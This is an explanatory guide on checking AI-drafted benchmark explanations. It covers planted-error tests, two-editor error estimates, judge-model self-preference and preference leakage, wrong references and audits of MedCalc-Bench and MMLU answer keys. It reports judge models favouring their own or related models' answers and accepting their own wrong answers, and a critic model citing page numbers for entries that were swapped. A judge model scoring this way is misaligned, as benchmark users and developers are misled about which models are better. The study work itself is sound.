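*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) lists other alterations, including changing a number so that it contradicts another part of the text, strengthening a claim beyond its evidence, and reversing a conclusion or the direction of a trend. In the phenytoin explanation, the planter could write that removal speeds up to match the larger dose, or delete the sentence about the enzymes' limit.

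The drafting model's real mistakes make more natural tests for editors than invented ones. If one pharmacist finds an error in a pilot batch, the uncorrected draft can go to a different pharmacist as a test. Such tests will still be somewhat too easy, because they include only errors that someone has already found.

### A test with experts who judged first

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) combined planted errors with the order recommended here. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 educational videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI system's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. The participants knew the AI could be wrong but not that anyone had planted errors.

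People who judged before seeing the AI's scores caught 44% of the planted errors. Disagreeing with an altered score counted as a catch. They also disagreed with 10% of the AI scores that were right. Judging first therefore doesn't guarantee a high catch rate. It may still have raised the rate, but we can't tell without a comparison group that saw the AI's scores from the start.

Larger errors were caught more often. The catch rate was 29% for scores two points off, 41% for three and 55% for four. If a benchmark's planted errors are more obvious than its natural ones, their catch rates could differ by a similar amount.

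The experts often recognised a bad score without acting on it. They revised their own ratings in 21% of cases where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct. Their own ratings may have needed no change, but an editor who doubts a draft and leaves it unchanged has not removed the error. The editing form should therefore require editors to act on every doubt by correcting the claim, finding a source for it, or sending it to the second pharmacist.

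Dong and colleagues also discarded 8 of their 34 planted errors, because the experts' consensus was unclear or because spotting the error took knowledge from outside the video. A benchmark team should have a second expert confirm that each planted error is really an error. False alarms also affect the budget. If pharmacists wrongly objected to 10% of the 425 sound drafts, they would create about 42 disputes in addition to any over real errors.

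Planting errors may also make editors more vigilant than they would be in ordinary work, because they keep finding mistakes. Forty extra errors would raise the share of faulty drafts from 15% to 23%.

### Estimating the remaining errors from two editors

In another method, which needs no planted errors, two pharmacists edit the same drafts separately and the developers compare the errors they find. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012) traces the technique to 1896, when Petersen devised it to estimate how many fish were migrating into a Danish fjord.

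Suppose each pharmacist finds 45 errors and 27 of these are the same. The second pharmacist has then found 27 of the first one's 45, or 60%. If that is also the second pharmacist's catch rate for errors in general, the 45 errors they found are 60% of the total:

total errors = errors found by A × errors found by B / errors found by both = 45 × 45 / 27 = 75

Between them they have found 63, so 12 remain. This only works if finding an error is no more likely for one editor when the other has found it too. In practice, both editors tend to find the obvious errors and miss the subtle ones, even if they never speak to each other. Suppose the true total is still 75 but the two lists have 36 errors in common:

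| | 27 in common | 36 in common |
|---|---|---|
| Found by at least one editor | 63 | 54 |
| Estimated total | 75 | 56 |
| Estimated number still missing | 12 | 2 |
| Actual number still missing | 12 | 21 |

When editors miss the same errors, the draft seems more accurate than it is. In the second case, the developers would conclude that the benchmark had almost no errors when 21 of its explanations were still wrong.

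Webster and Kemp found that the widely used formulas often underestimate the total, even when the editors are independent. Chance also affects the estimate, particularly if the developers save money by having two pharmacists edit only a sample. In a sample of 100 explanations with 15 errors, each pharmacist might find 9. If they had 6 in common, the estimated total would be about 14, but if they had 4 in common, it would be about 20. Scaled up to 500 explanations, the estimates would be about 68 and 101 errors.

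### Errors that both methods miss

Neither method counts mistakes that every expert shares with the drafting model. The person planting errors can only plant errors they recognise, and two editors who believe the same false statement will both leave it in.

In a natural example from the *EduPanel* study, the narration of a biology video placed the copying of DNA in the first stage of meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm. DNA is copied before the division begins. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, though one remarked that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. Any two of them would have missed the error as editors, and the two-editor estimate would not have included it. The AI system flagged the error, and an editor could also have found it by checking a biology textbook. Source checks should therefore cover claims that nobody doubts.

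Editors who saw the same draft can't confirm each other's work independently. Developers who want to report agreement between experts should therefore calculate it from the locked notes, which the pharmacists wrote before they opened the draft.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 tested whether people check AI output better when it is presented differently. The most promising approach was to show them the evidence without the model's conclusion.

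In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters judged the accuracy of statements that a fact-checking model was unsure about. When the model's verdict was correct, raters who saw the evidence it had found, but not the verdict, were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% without help. When the verdict was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time with the evidence and 61.5% without it, not a significant difference. Fuller forms of assistance led to over-reliance and did not improve accuracy overall. For the pharmacology benchmark, this suggests showing editors the source passages before the drafting model's argument.

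Showing two conflicting answers worked less well. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, gave lay participants questions on which GPT-5-mini had low confidence, along with the model's two most likely answers and a short explanation of each. Accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. People improved by 17.4 points on questions the model got right, but by only 5.3 points on those it got wrong, which could have been chance. They tended to anchor on the first answer and discount the second, even when the second was correct. Anyone who shows editors two drafts should at least randomise their order.

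Marking uncertain claims had unwelcome side effects in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), where 192 lay participants answered medical questions with help from a model that was wrong half the time. When the display coloured individual words by the model's uncertainty, participants agreed with the model 73.0% of the time, compared with 67.4% without marks. When the display gave an uncertainty figure for each step of the reasoning, they opened the linked sources in 32% of cases instead of 56%. Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in every group, with no significant differences. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the step-by-step figures made people feel able to judge reliability without looking anything up, which an editor should not do.

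Highlights that link a model's reasoning to facts in the question have a similar drawback. In *HoT* (2025), they made checking about 15 seconds faster but also made people more inclined to believe the answer.

The evidence on forcing people to reflect is contradictory. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 online participants reviewed AI-written plans and drafts, some with planted errors. Those who first had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, but not significantly fewer than people with no such exercise. After adjustment for the task and for differences between participants, the exercise was associated with less accurate feedback than no exercise.

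These participants were mostly lay people, and many were choosing an answer rather than correcting a text. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) likewise notes that earlier research on over-reliance mainly used multiple-choice decisions. Pharmacists who edit explanations could respond differently to any of these remedies.

### A second model as critic

A critic model can find many errors, but results vary widely. In Litvak's test, the best single model caught 71 of 100 planted errors, for about 30 cents per paper, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were omissions. The best of several automated reviewers in *ProReviewer* (2026) found only 27% of the errors in 115 papers with one planted error each.

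In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025), a model checked a table of information taken from research papers. It accepted nine of ten wrong publication dates and all 40 entries that the researchers had swapped, and it cited page numbers to support the swapped entries. A critic's approval is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is sound. Its objections are more useful as leads for the pharmacist, but checking them takes time. The model that caught 71 errors made 512 comments on ten papers, and Litvak did not measure how many of the other comments were right.

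A second model is also less independent than a second expert. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), models and experts listed the limitations of research papers. The models tended to name the same limitations, while the experts generally named different, complementary ones. Critics can also be anchored by earlier scores. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) points out that the direct way to prevent this is to remove those scores from what the model sees, so a critic's input should not show whether an editor has approved the draft.

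The best time to use a critic is after the pharmacist has finished looking for omissions, when its comments can no longer influence the pharmacist's first judgement. Its contribution can then be measured on the planted errors. If it found 8 of the 16 planted errors that the pharmacists had missed, and the pharmacists accepted those objections, the combined catch rate would be 32 out of 40, or 80%. At that rate, about 15 of the 75 natural errors would remain instead of 30, just few enough for the stronger model to rank above the related one.

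## Scoring answers against edited explanations

The wording, choice of steps and mistakes that remain from the draft can affect the scores more or less, depending on how the benchmark compares answers with the edited explanations.

### Two correct answers to one question

Suppose two models answer the phenytoin question. One writes an answer much like the explanation:

> Liver enzymes break down phenytoin. These enzymes are already close to their limit at ordinary doses, so they cannot keep up with the larger dose, and the level rises by more than a third. The answer is D.

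The other uses the formula for the steady level:

> The liver can remove at most about 500 mg of phenytoin a day. The steady level is 4 × dose / (500 − dose), which gives 6 mg per litre at 300 mg a day and 16 at 400 mg. The level more than doubles, so the answer is D.

Both answers are correct and both give a sound reason, but most scoring methods favour the one in words.

| Scoring method | Answer in words | Answer by formula | What it can reward |
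|---|---|---|---|
| Exact final answer | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | Only the recorded answer |
| Word overlap | 86% | 39% | The draft's wording |
| Embedding similarity | Probably higher | Probably lower | The draft's general content and manner |
| Key steps | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | The draft's choice of steps |
| Rubric | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | The draft's choice of criteria |
| Judge model given the explanation | Probably full marks | Depends on the instructions | Any of these, plus text the judge prefers |

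Word overlap here means the share of the explanation's 36 words that also appear in the answer. The answer that uses a formula contains 14 of them, including nine words like "the" and "at", so it scores 39%. If the answer written in words said "less than a third" and chose B, it would be wrong but would still score 83%. Some versions of the method count whole phrases, which also rewards answers that follow the draft's order.

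Embedding similarity turns each text into a list of numbers and measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction. It handles synonyms, such as "hepatic" for "in the liver", better than word overlap does, but a change from "more" to "less" may barely affect the score. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, found that judge models with a human-written reference agreed with experts better than word-overlap and embedding measures did. Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, tried ROSCOE, a set of automatic measures designed for reasoning, and found its scores noisy because it needs a step-by-step format and is very sensitive to how a model writes.

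Scoring by key steps removes most of the influence of the draft's wording, but it still depends on which steps the draft included. Under strict scoring, the answer that uses a formula gets credit for mentioning the liver and for its conclusion. It leaves out the enzymes and the point that removal cannot keep pace, although both follow from its numbers.

A rubric can also cover presentation. In *FORCE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of financial research, one criterion requires a "Company Overview" section and another requires the response to define uncommon acronyms. A finance professional may well want both. But if a model drafts a rubric that requires a section its own answers usually have, an editor could approve the criterion without noticing that it favours related models.

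### The judge's preference and the reference's content

A judge model may give higher scores to text that resembles its own, whatever the explanation contains. The explanation may also include points that models related to the one that drafted it tend to make, so those models' answers look more complete to any judge.

A related model that starts its phenytoin answer with the same 33% calculation as the draft gets credit for it even if the judge comes from an unrelated developer. If a pharmacist had written the explanation without a draft, that advantage would disappear, but a judge from the drafting model's family might still score the related model higher for its phrasing.

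Developers can tell these effects apart by changing either the judge or the explanations and keeping the other fixed. If a model's lead shrinks when a different judge grades against the same explanations, the original judge's preference probably contributed to the lead. If the lead shrinks when the same judge uses explanations from experts who saw no draft, the edited explanations probably contributed.

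Grading against a reference answer can penalise less detailed answers even when no model drafted the reference. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of questions about statutes, a judge model graded GPT-4o's answers against official ones, and two of the researchers graded them too. The researchers accepted 72.0% of the answers and the judge accepted 62.1%. Of all the answers, the judge rejected 10.8% that the researchers had accepted, and accepted 0.9% that they had rejected. Some of the answers the judge rejected were consistent with the official answer but less specific. A model that usually includes the same details as the reference would lose fewer points for this reason.

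*When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* gives an extreme example from search. If researchers define the relevant documents as the top 20 results from BM25, a classic search method, BM25 will get a perfect score whether or not its results are useful.

### Preference leakage

*Preference Leakage*, which Li and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2026, is the best-known measurement of how judges favour related models. In the full experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts, and they trained separate copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the copies' responses on two benchmarks, Arena-Hard (500 questions) and AlpacaEval 2.0 (805).

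Let WR(i, j) be the win rate that judge j gives to the copy trained on model i's answers. The leakage score for models i and j is:

excess for i = (WR(i, i) − average for i) / average for i

average for i = (WR(i, i) + WR(i, j)) / 2

leakage score = (excess for i + excess for j) / 2

In an evenly matched pair, a score of 23.6% would mean that each judge gives its own copy about 62% of the wins, while the other judge gives that copy about 38%.

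| Models that wrote the training answers and judged | Mistral-7B copies | Qwen-2.5-14B copies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The near-zero scores in the last row show that bias doesn't always appear, even when a judge grades a copy trained on its own answers.

Li and colleagues found lower scores for looser relations, down to 2.8% for judges from an older series (GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro). These lower scores come only from tests with the Mistral copies and training answers from GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5.

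Fine-tuning on a model's answers had the largest effect. When the team instead put four examples of each large model's answers in the prompt, the score was −2.7%. Bias was smallest on questions with definite answers, such as those in mathematics, and more obvious on writing and programming.

The judges' preference for their own copies did not seem to come from recognising them. When asked to identify their own copy's responses, the judges were right only 30% to 53% of the time. But a small classifier could identify which of three copies had written a response 82.4% of the time, so the copies had picked up distinctive features from their training data.

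The score shows that two judges disagree, each in favor of its own copies, but it can't show which judge is closer to the truth because the main experiment has no human verdicts.

The study covers training data and judges, not edited explanations, but it is reasonable to infer that editing won't remove this bias, because the features the judge favours are in the tested model's answer. If GPT-4o drafted the pharmacology explanations and also judged the answers, it could favour a model trained on its output even if the pharmacists had rewritten every explanation. Scoring against fixed key steps should leave less room for this preference than giving an overall mark for quality, but the experiment did not test this.

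### Self-preference after controlling for quality

A judge may give its own answers high marks because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares a judge's scores for its own responses with "gold" scores from other models, which stand in for the responses' actual quality. It reports that both the style of a response and the judge's later training affect self-preference. The gold scores came from GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, which could make the same mistakes as the judge.

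*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a stricter way to measure self-preference on hard questions. It compares how often a judge votes for its own wrong answer with how often it votes for a wrong answer from a similarly capable model. Only the difference counts as self-preference, because a judge can also choose a wrong answer out of confusion.

The raw scores in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) show why such controls are needed. Of ten judges, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored their own work significantly higher than other models' work, by 1.09, 0.86 and 0.51 points. Grok 4.3 and a small Qwen model scored their own significantly lower, by 0.67 and 0.90 points. The study reports that the apparent self-preference disappeared once controls were applied. However, labels stating whether a text was the judge's own shifted scores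 in both directions, so developers should at least remove model names before grading.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reaches a different result for medical answers. Every judge, including the Qwen models, ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. The effect was largest for two GPT models, which came second and fourth in overall performance. Because this method compares rankings of the same answer, differences in quality between answers can't explain the gap. Two other measures of self-preference gave different patterns, though. One counted how often a judge put its own answer first, regardless of whether the answer deserved it.

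The bias can extend to other models in the judge's family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research by Pombal and colleagues that found same-family preference even when judges graded with rubrics, and other work that still found it after adjusting for response quality.

Together these results suggest that some self-preference is real, but that raw score gaps are a poor guide to its size. Self-preference may also have little to do with style. Krumdick and colleagues used human correctness labels and found that judges accepted their own wrong responses more often, on average, than other models' wrong responses. A model that gets a fact wrong when answering will tend to accept the same error when judging, whatever style the answer is written in. This is a more serious problem for a benchmark than a preference for certain styles, because rewriting the answers in a different style would not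 remove it.

### What happens when the reference is wrong

Krumdick and colleagues also tested how the source and accuracy of a reference affect grading. They began with 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a widely used benchmark. GPT-4 had written the references for these questions, and 15 of the references were wrong or inconsistent. One question was to find the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3), which is 3. GPT-4 made a sign error, got 0, and concluded that the three points lay on a line.

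The team corrected these references and added 160 business and finance questions with references written by experts. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three analysts labelled each of the 1,200 responses as correct or incorrect. Five of the models then acted as judges with different kinds of reference. Their agreement with the analysts, measured by Cohen's kappa on a scale up to 1, was:

| Reference given to the judges | Kappa |
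|---|---|
| Written by a human expert | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o and checked as correct | 0.61 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Wrong | 0.21 |

Model-written references that had been checked therefore gave most of the benefit of human-written ones, which is encouraging for edited explanations. A wrong reference was much worse than none, mainly because it led judges to reject correct responses. An unrelated reference did not have this effect, so a reference with a small mistake can do more harm than an obviously irrelevant one.

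The analysts could see the human-written reference and were told to grade as if it were correct. This probably favors that reference, since judges who received it worked from the same text as the analysts. Some of the gap between 0.69 and 0.61 may come from this rather than from defects in GPT-4o's references.

References that a judge model writes for itself are least useful on questions it can't answer. When GPT-4o had to choose the more correct of two responses, its kappa on questions it could answer was 0.78 without a reference, 0.86 with its own and 0.92 with a human one. On questions it couldn't answer, its own reference lowered kappa from 0.30 to 0.16, while a human one raised it to 0.83. When an editor misses a drafting model's mistake, a judge from the same model family is in much the same position as one using its own reference.

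The judges were especially likely to accept their own wrong responses when they had no reference or one they had written themselves. Krumdick and colleagues warn that a model's own references can increase self-preference even if they improve overall agreement. Their experiment did not include editing, and they left a fuller study of checked model-written references to later work.

The prompt also affects whether a judge follows a wrong reference. In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, when the references were random wrong answers, GPT-4o lost 49 points of accuracy on one set of science questions, but only 34 when instructed more firmly to follow the reference. When the wrong answers were plausible, asking it to reason before grading reduced the loss on all four question sets, in one case from 11 points to 2.

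Those experiments counted following the wrong reference as success, but on a real benchmark, doing so would mean rejecting correct answers and rewarding shared errors. If an explanation wrongly named the kidneys, a judge that reasoned carefully from it might repeat the mistake more consistently. Letting the judge overrule the explanation isn't safe either, because the judge can be wrong. Krumdick and colleagues told their analysts to grade by the reference but note any suspected error in it, which is a sensible compromise. Developers can then send those notes to an expert.

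It is unclear whether newer models will overrule references more often. *Task Matters* (2025) argues that stronger models may make the problem worse, based on how GPT-5.2 handled conflicts between its own knowledge and a text. But Lee and colleagues tested grading directly, and GPT-5 followed wrong references almost as well as correct ones.

Even a correct reference can mislead when many answers are acceptable. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, found that a reference helped judges on questions with a single answer. In news summarisation, a reference summary alone was no more useful than none. Giving judges the source article raised their precision, the share of their complaints that point to a real error, but adding the reference summary removed 82% of that gain. Benchmark explanations probably fall between the two cases. The phenytoin question, for example,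 has one correct option but several sound ways to reach it.

### Which remedies address which problem

None of the usual remedies deals with style, choice of steps and wrong content equally well.

| Remedy | Style | Choice of steps | Wrong content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept several valid solutions | Little effect | Helps | Rescues some correct answers |
| Score claims instead of wording | Helps | Little effect | No effect |
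| Rewrite references in a neutral style | May help | No effect | No effect |
| Use judges from other developers | Helps | No effect | Unreliable |
| Have people grade a sample | Can reveal bias | Can reveal bias | Can reveal errors if graders check sources |

The phenytoin question has several valid solutions, so the pharmacists could add a second list of key steps: the liver has a maximum rate of removal, the formula gives the steady level, the level rises from 6 to 16 mg per litre, and this rise is more than a third. If the benchmark scores each answer against both lists and keeps the better result, an answer that uses the formula gets four out of four. An expert or an unrelated model should write the new list, because the drafting model might repeat its mistakes.

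If the original list wrongly names the kidneys, an answer with the same mistake still gets full marks, even when the second list is correct. The second list only helps correct answers that match it.

**Claims instead of wording.** Breaking an explanation into claims prevents an answer from gaining points by copying its phrases. It doesn't remove unnecessary claims, so editors should also mark which ones a good answer must contain, as TREC assessors did when they labelled some facts "vital". For example, the calculation that 400 mg is 33% more than 300 mg could stay in the explanation as an optional step that earns no points. Breaking up the explanation also doesn't correct any false claims in it.

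Li and colleagues had a small Qwen model rewrite the fine-tuned copies' responses while keeping their meaning. When they repeated the GPT-4o and Gemini comparison with a newer Gemini judge, the leakage score was 17.5% before rewriting. It fell to 9.0% when the rewriter removed stylistic features, 9.8% when it removed formatting and 11.2% when it changed the wording. For Llama and Gemini, the score started at 18.8% and fell only to between 14.5% and 18.2%.

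In a second test, paraphrasing did not reduce the bias. The team took human-labelled comparisons in which one response came from a model trained on GPT-4's output, and measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly favoured that response than wrongly rejected it. This bias was 17.8 without any remedy and 18.7 after paraphrasing. Adjusting the scores with a separate set of examples worked best, reducing the bias to 7.3.

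Both tests involved rewriting the answers being judged, so they don't show that rewriting the references would help. Rewriting the references might reduce their word overlap with answers from related models, but the model doing the rewriting can also add its own style and new mistakes. A human editor should therefore compare each rewritten reference with the original.

**Judges from other developers.** *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German law exams, uses judges from OpenAI, Alibaba's Qwen team and DeepSeek, and takes the median of their scores. The median limits the influence of one unusually generous or harsh judge, but a mistake in the shared reference can still affect all the scores, as it can with ERI's three judges.

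Different judges can also make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a specialised grading model made 92 errors on material from HealthBench. Three language models from different developers repeated its wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, compared with 27.5% expected if their errors were independent. Changing the judge therefore does little to remove errors that many models share, though it works well against a judge's bias towards its own style.

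For every case in *GPBam*, the judges also grade the reference solution, a solution to a different case, and an answer that only repeats the facts. Developers of other benchmarks could copy this check and add a correct answer that uses different reasoning from the reference solution. If the reference solution scores much higher than that answer, the judges are probably rewarding resemblance to the reference.

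**Source passages.** Kumar and colleagues found that access to source material mattered more than the choice of judge. On one set of factual claims, it raised three judges' balanced accuracy from 0.57–0.59 to 0.78–0.80, where 0.5 is chance. In another test, a judge given only the most relevant 11% of the source kept 98% of its ability to find errors. The pharmacists already recorded a passage for each claim while editing, so they could give the judge these short passages. This addresses wrong content more directly than changing judges, provided the passages are correct and cover the other valid routes.

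### Grading a sample by hand

Human grading is the most direct way to check whether a judge model scores related models fairly. Like the editors, the graders should form their own view from the question and reliable sources before they see the judge's verdict and the edited explanation. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* cites an experiment by Agudo and colleagues in which people who saw a system's assessment first usually agreed with it, even when it was wrong.

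One grader isn't enough. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three human examiners gave the same Thai bar-exam essay 1, 7 and 8 points, while three judge models gave it 5.5 or 6. The strictest examiner marked the essay down because it omitted the decisive section of the law. The models' close agreement doesn't show whether that omission deserved such a low mark. Human graders can also reward fluent writing. Li, Ganti and colleagues found that people's preferences depended partly on plausibility, defined as sounding right regardless of truth.

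Developers can use the sample to correct the judge's scores. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds two error rates into its estimates: the share of correct answers the judge accepts and the share of wrong answers it accepts. In its simplest form, the correction is:

corrected score = (measured score − wrong answers accepted) / (correct answers accepted − wrong answers accepted)

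All the terms are proportions. For the statute questions, the judge accepted 85% of correct answers and 3.2% of wrong ones, so the corrected value of the measured 62.1% score is (0.621 − 0.032) / (0.85 − 0.032), or 72%. This matches the human result because both acceptance rates come from the same answers.

The rates must be estimated separately for each tested model. In the pharmacology benchmark, the judge accepts 98.4% of correct answers from both the related model and the equally good unrelated one, but it accepts 17.8% of the related model's wrong answers and only 7.6% of the unrelated model's. Correcting the related model's score with its own rates lowers it from 79.4% to its true value of 76.4%. Using the unrelated model's rates instead lowers it only to 79.0%, which leaves most of the unfair advantage in place.

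A small sample can't measure these rates well. If graders checked 100 random answers from each model, they would expect to find about four that the judge wrongly accepted from the related model and two from the unrelated one. Chance could easily produce or hide a difference of that size.

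## Testing a finished benchmark for wrong explanations and favoured models

Some errors remain even after careful editing. After a benchmark's release, anyone with the data can look for them by working out the answers again. A separate test can show whether models related to the drafting model score higher than they should, though detecting a small advantage takes many questions.

### The MedCalc-Bench audit

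*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) audited MedCalc-Bench, which tests models on calculating medical scores from patient notes. Its test set has 1,047 questions covering 55 calculators, such as the Glasgow Coma Scale. The benchmark's developers used GPT-3.5 to match notes with questions and GPT-4 to extract the relevant facts from each note. Scripts then computed the reference answer, or label. A model's numerical answer counts as correct if it is within 5% of the label.

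The team began with an automated check to see whether a full audit was worthwhile. Five times per question, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, reviewed the note, question and label, along with the record of how the original pipeline had produced the label. In 279 cases (26.6%), at least four of the five runs found a clinically meaningful error. A physician reviewed seven of these and agreed with all seven.

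The second phase was a blind recomputation, in which Gemini worked out answers without seeing the recorded ones. Five new runs received only the note and the question. They could look up the scoring rule, run code, and decline to answer if the note lacked necessary information. The team accepted a new label if four runs agreed, or if three agreed and another came close. This produced labels for 887 questions, and 220 of those labels differed from the originals by more than the 5% tolerance. For another 66 questions, the runs agreed that no answer was possible. Together, these 286 questions make up 27.3% of the test set.

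In one case, GPT-4 had apparently mistaken a patient's haemoglobin value for albumin. The script for the Glasgow Coma Scale counted one feature twice. Another question asked for a sodium correction meant for high blood sugar, but the patient's blood sugar was low.

Finally, three physicians answered 50 of the most disputed questions, in most cases without seeing either label. They agreed with the new label on 37 (74%) and with the original on 10 (20%).

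Ye and colleagues describe 27% as a minimum, because the 160 questions on which Gemini's runs gave no consistent answer are probably harder and may have more wrong labels. But the 27% counts every disputed label, and some of those were right. If 20% of all 286 disputed labels were right, as in the physicians' sample, about 229 would be wrong, or 22% of the test set. The sample came from the largest disagreements, so a higher share of the labels could be right among the smaller ones. Even so, a large share of the test set's labels was clearly unreliable.

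### Why these errors lowered scores

In February 2026, the team tested four frontier models on the 887 questions. The models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% under the original labels, and the same answers scored 16 to 23 percentage points higher under the corrected labels. Anthropic had reported MedCalc-Bench results when it launched its healthcare product, and Ye and colleagues think those results also used the original labels.

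In the formula for measured scores, wrong references lower a score by r(t − s). The new labels differ from the old on 286 of 887 questions, so r is about 32%. A drop of 16 to 23 points therefore means that t exceeds s by 50 to 71 points, so on the disputed questions the models matched the new labels far more often than they repeated the old pipeline's mistakes.

This is unsurprising given the kinds of mistakes involved. A model that looks up the Glasgow Coma Scale has no reason to reproduce a bug in someone's script, and confusing two laboratory values is a slip rather than a common misconception. The tested models were also much newer than GPT-4 and could search the web and run code.

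*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports the opposite result for a collection of scanned documents that models sort by type. The models had trained on labels with the same sorts of error as the test labels. On the 1,166 test pages whose labels the audit changed, LayoutLMv3 gave the old label 75.8% of the time and the corrected one 15.7%. For a much simpler model, the figures were 56.8% and 34.6%. Correcting the test labels raised the simpler model's score by about 2 points and lowered LayoutLMv3's by 0.2. Only the two models that had scored highest under the old labels scored lower under the corrected ones.

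Inherited errors therefore favour models that have learned to reproduce them over models that answer correctly. Ye and colleagues show how a model could learn such errors from MedCalc-Bench. They trained two copies of the small model Qwen3-8B on the same 4,593 questions, rewarding one for matching the original labels and the other for matching Gemini's. Both began with 28% accuracy on the 50 physician-labelled questions. The copy trained on the original labels reached 38.4%, and the copy trained on Gemini's reached 51.9%. The gap was 8.7 points on the 887 questions scored against Gemini's labels and about 1 point on other medical tests.

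### Relabelling with one model

Replacing GPT-4's labels with Gemini's makes the benchmark more accurate, but it also makes testing Gemini models circular, because they are scored against Gemini's own labels. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that if Gemini consistently misreads a scoring rule, all five runs may agree on the wrong answer. The physicians disagreed with 13 of the 50 new labels they reviewed, and nobody has checked most of the others.

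Varying the prompt might not help. In Ding's experiment, people ran GPT-4.1 on the same GPQA questions, each using their own prompts. On 28% of the questions, the model was confidently wrong for everyone.

A different model can help if it makes different errors. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) tested ways of predicting whether Qwen2.5-7B had correctly answered questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark covering many academic subjects. Each method was scored by the chance that it gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one, where 50% is no better than guessing. Agreement with two large models from other families scored 77.4%, about 12 points more than agreement among 100 of Qwen's own answers, and cost far less. But agreement with a typical pair of other models was not significantly better than agreement among Qwen's own answers, and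 for Phi-3-mini, even the two large models brought no gain.

In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, a second-stage checker gained 10.0 points over the judge it replaced when their errors were least alike, and 3.0 points when their errors were most alike. The pair with the largest gain were two Qwen models of different sizes. The paper covers only six combinations, but the results suggest choosing an auditing model by comparing its mistakes with the drafting model's on questions with settled answers.

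Even a well-chosen auditor should identify disputes but not settle them. If the developers replace every disputed label with the auditor's answer, the auditor becomes a new drafting model whose answers nobody edits. They can keep the benefit of the recomputation by having experts decide the disputes and by excluding the auditing model from the ranking on any labels it supplied.

### When agreement among models points to a wrong key

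Models from several developers sometimes all give the same answer when the benchmark records a different one. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a December 2026 study of such cases by Liang Yue and Eric Vance at the University of Colorado Boulder. They gave 5,406 MMLU questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all 12 models gave the same answer, which differed from the recorded one.

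The key was wrong in all 63 cases that the researchers could resolve, and the models' shared answer was right in 61 of them. Of the other two questions, one had no fully correct option, and experts chose a different answer from the models on the second. The researchers could not resolve six more cases.

One question asked what happens to American net exports and GDP when somebody imports a Chinese-made entertainment system. According to the answer key, both fall. The models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. They were right, because the purchase adds as much to consumption as it subtracts from net exports.

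Of the 63 errors, the 34 that an earlier review had already identified provide the strongest evidence. *Are We Done with MMLU?* describes that review, a manual re-annotation of 5,700 questions. Yue and Vance identified the other 29 themselves, presumably knowing that all 12 models had rejected the key, so anchoring could have influenced some of those decisions.

Unanimous disagreement also missed most of the known errors. The earlier review had corrected 85 keys among the questions Yue and Vance used, and all 12 models disagreed with the original key on only 34 of those questions. The other 51 errors (60%) would have stayed in the benchmark if this had been the only check.

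Whether agreement is good evidence depends on how often models unite against a correct key. Let w be the share of keys that are wrong, c the chance that all the models agree on another answer when the key is wrong, and f the chance that they do so when it is right. Then, for a question on which they all reject the key:

chance that the key is wrong = wc / (wc + (1 − w)f)

For MMLU, c is about 40% (34 of 85). Even if all six unresolved keys were right, f would be only about 0.1%. With these rates, if 5% of a benchmark's keys were wrong, a unanimous objection would be correct about 95% of the time. On harder questions, f can be much higher. Liu's four models all gave the same wrong answer on 3.0% of GPQA questions. If f is 3.0% and everything else stays the same, the chance that the key is wrong falls to 41%. The comparison is rough, because the number of models differs and some of Liu's cases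 may have been errors in the key. But it shows that a unanimous objection can be nearly conclusive on one test, while on another the key is still more likely to be right than wrong.

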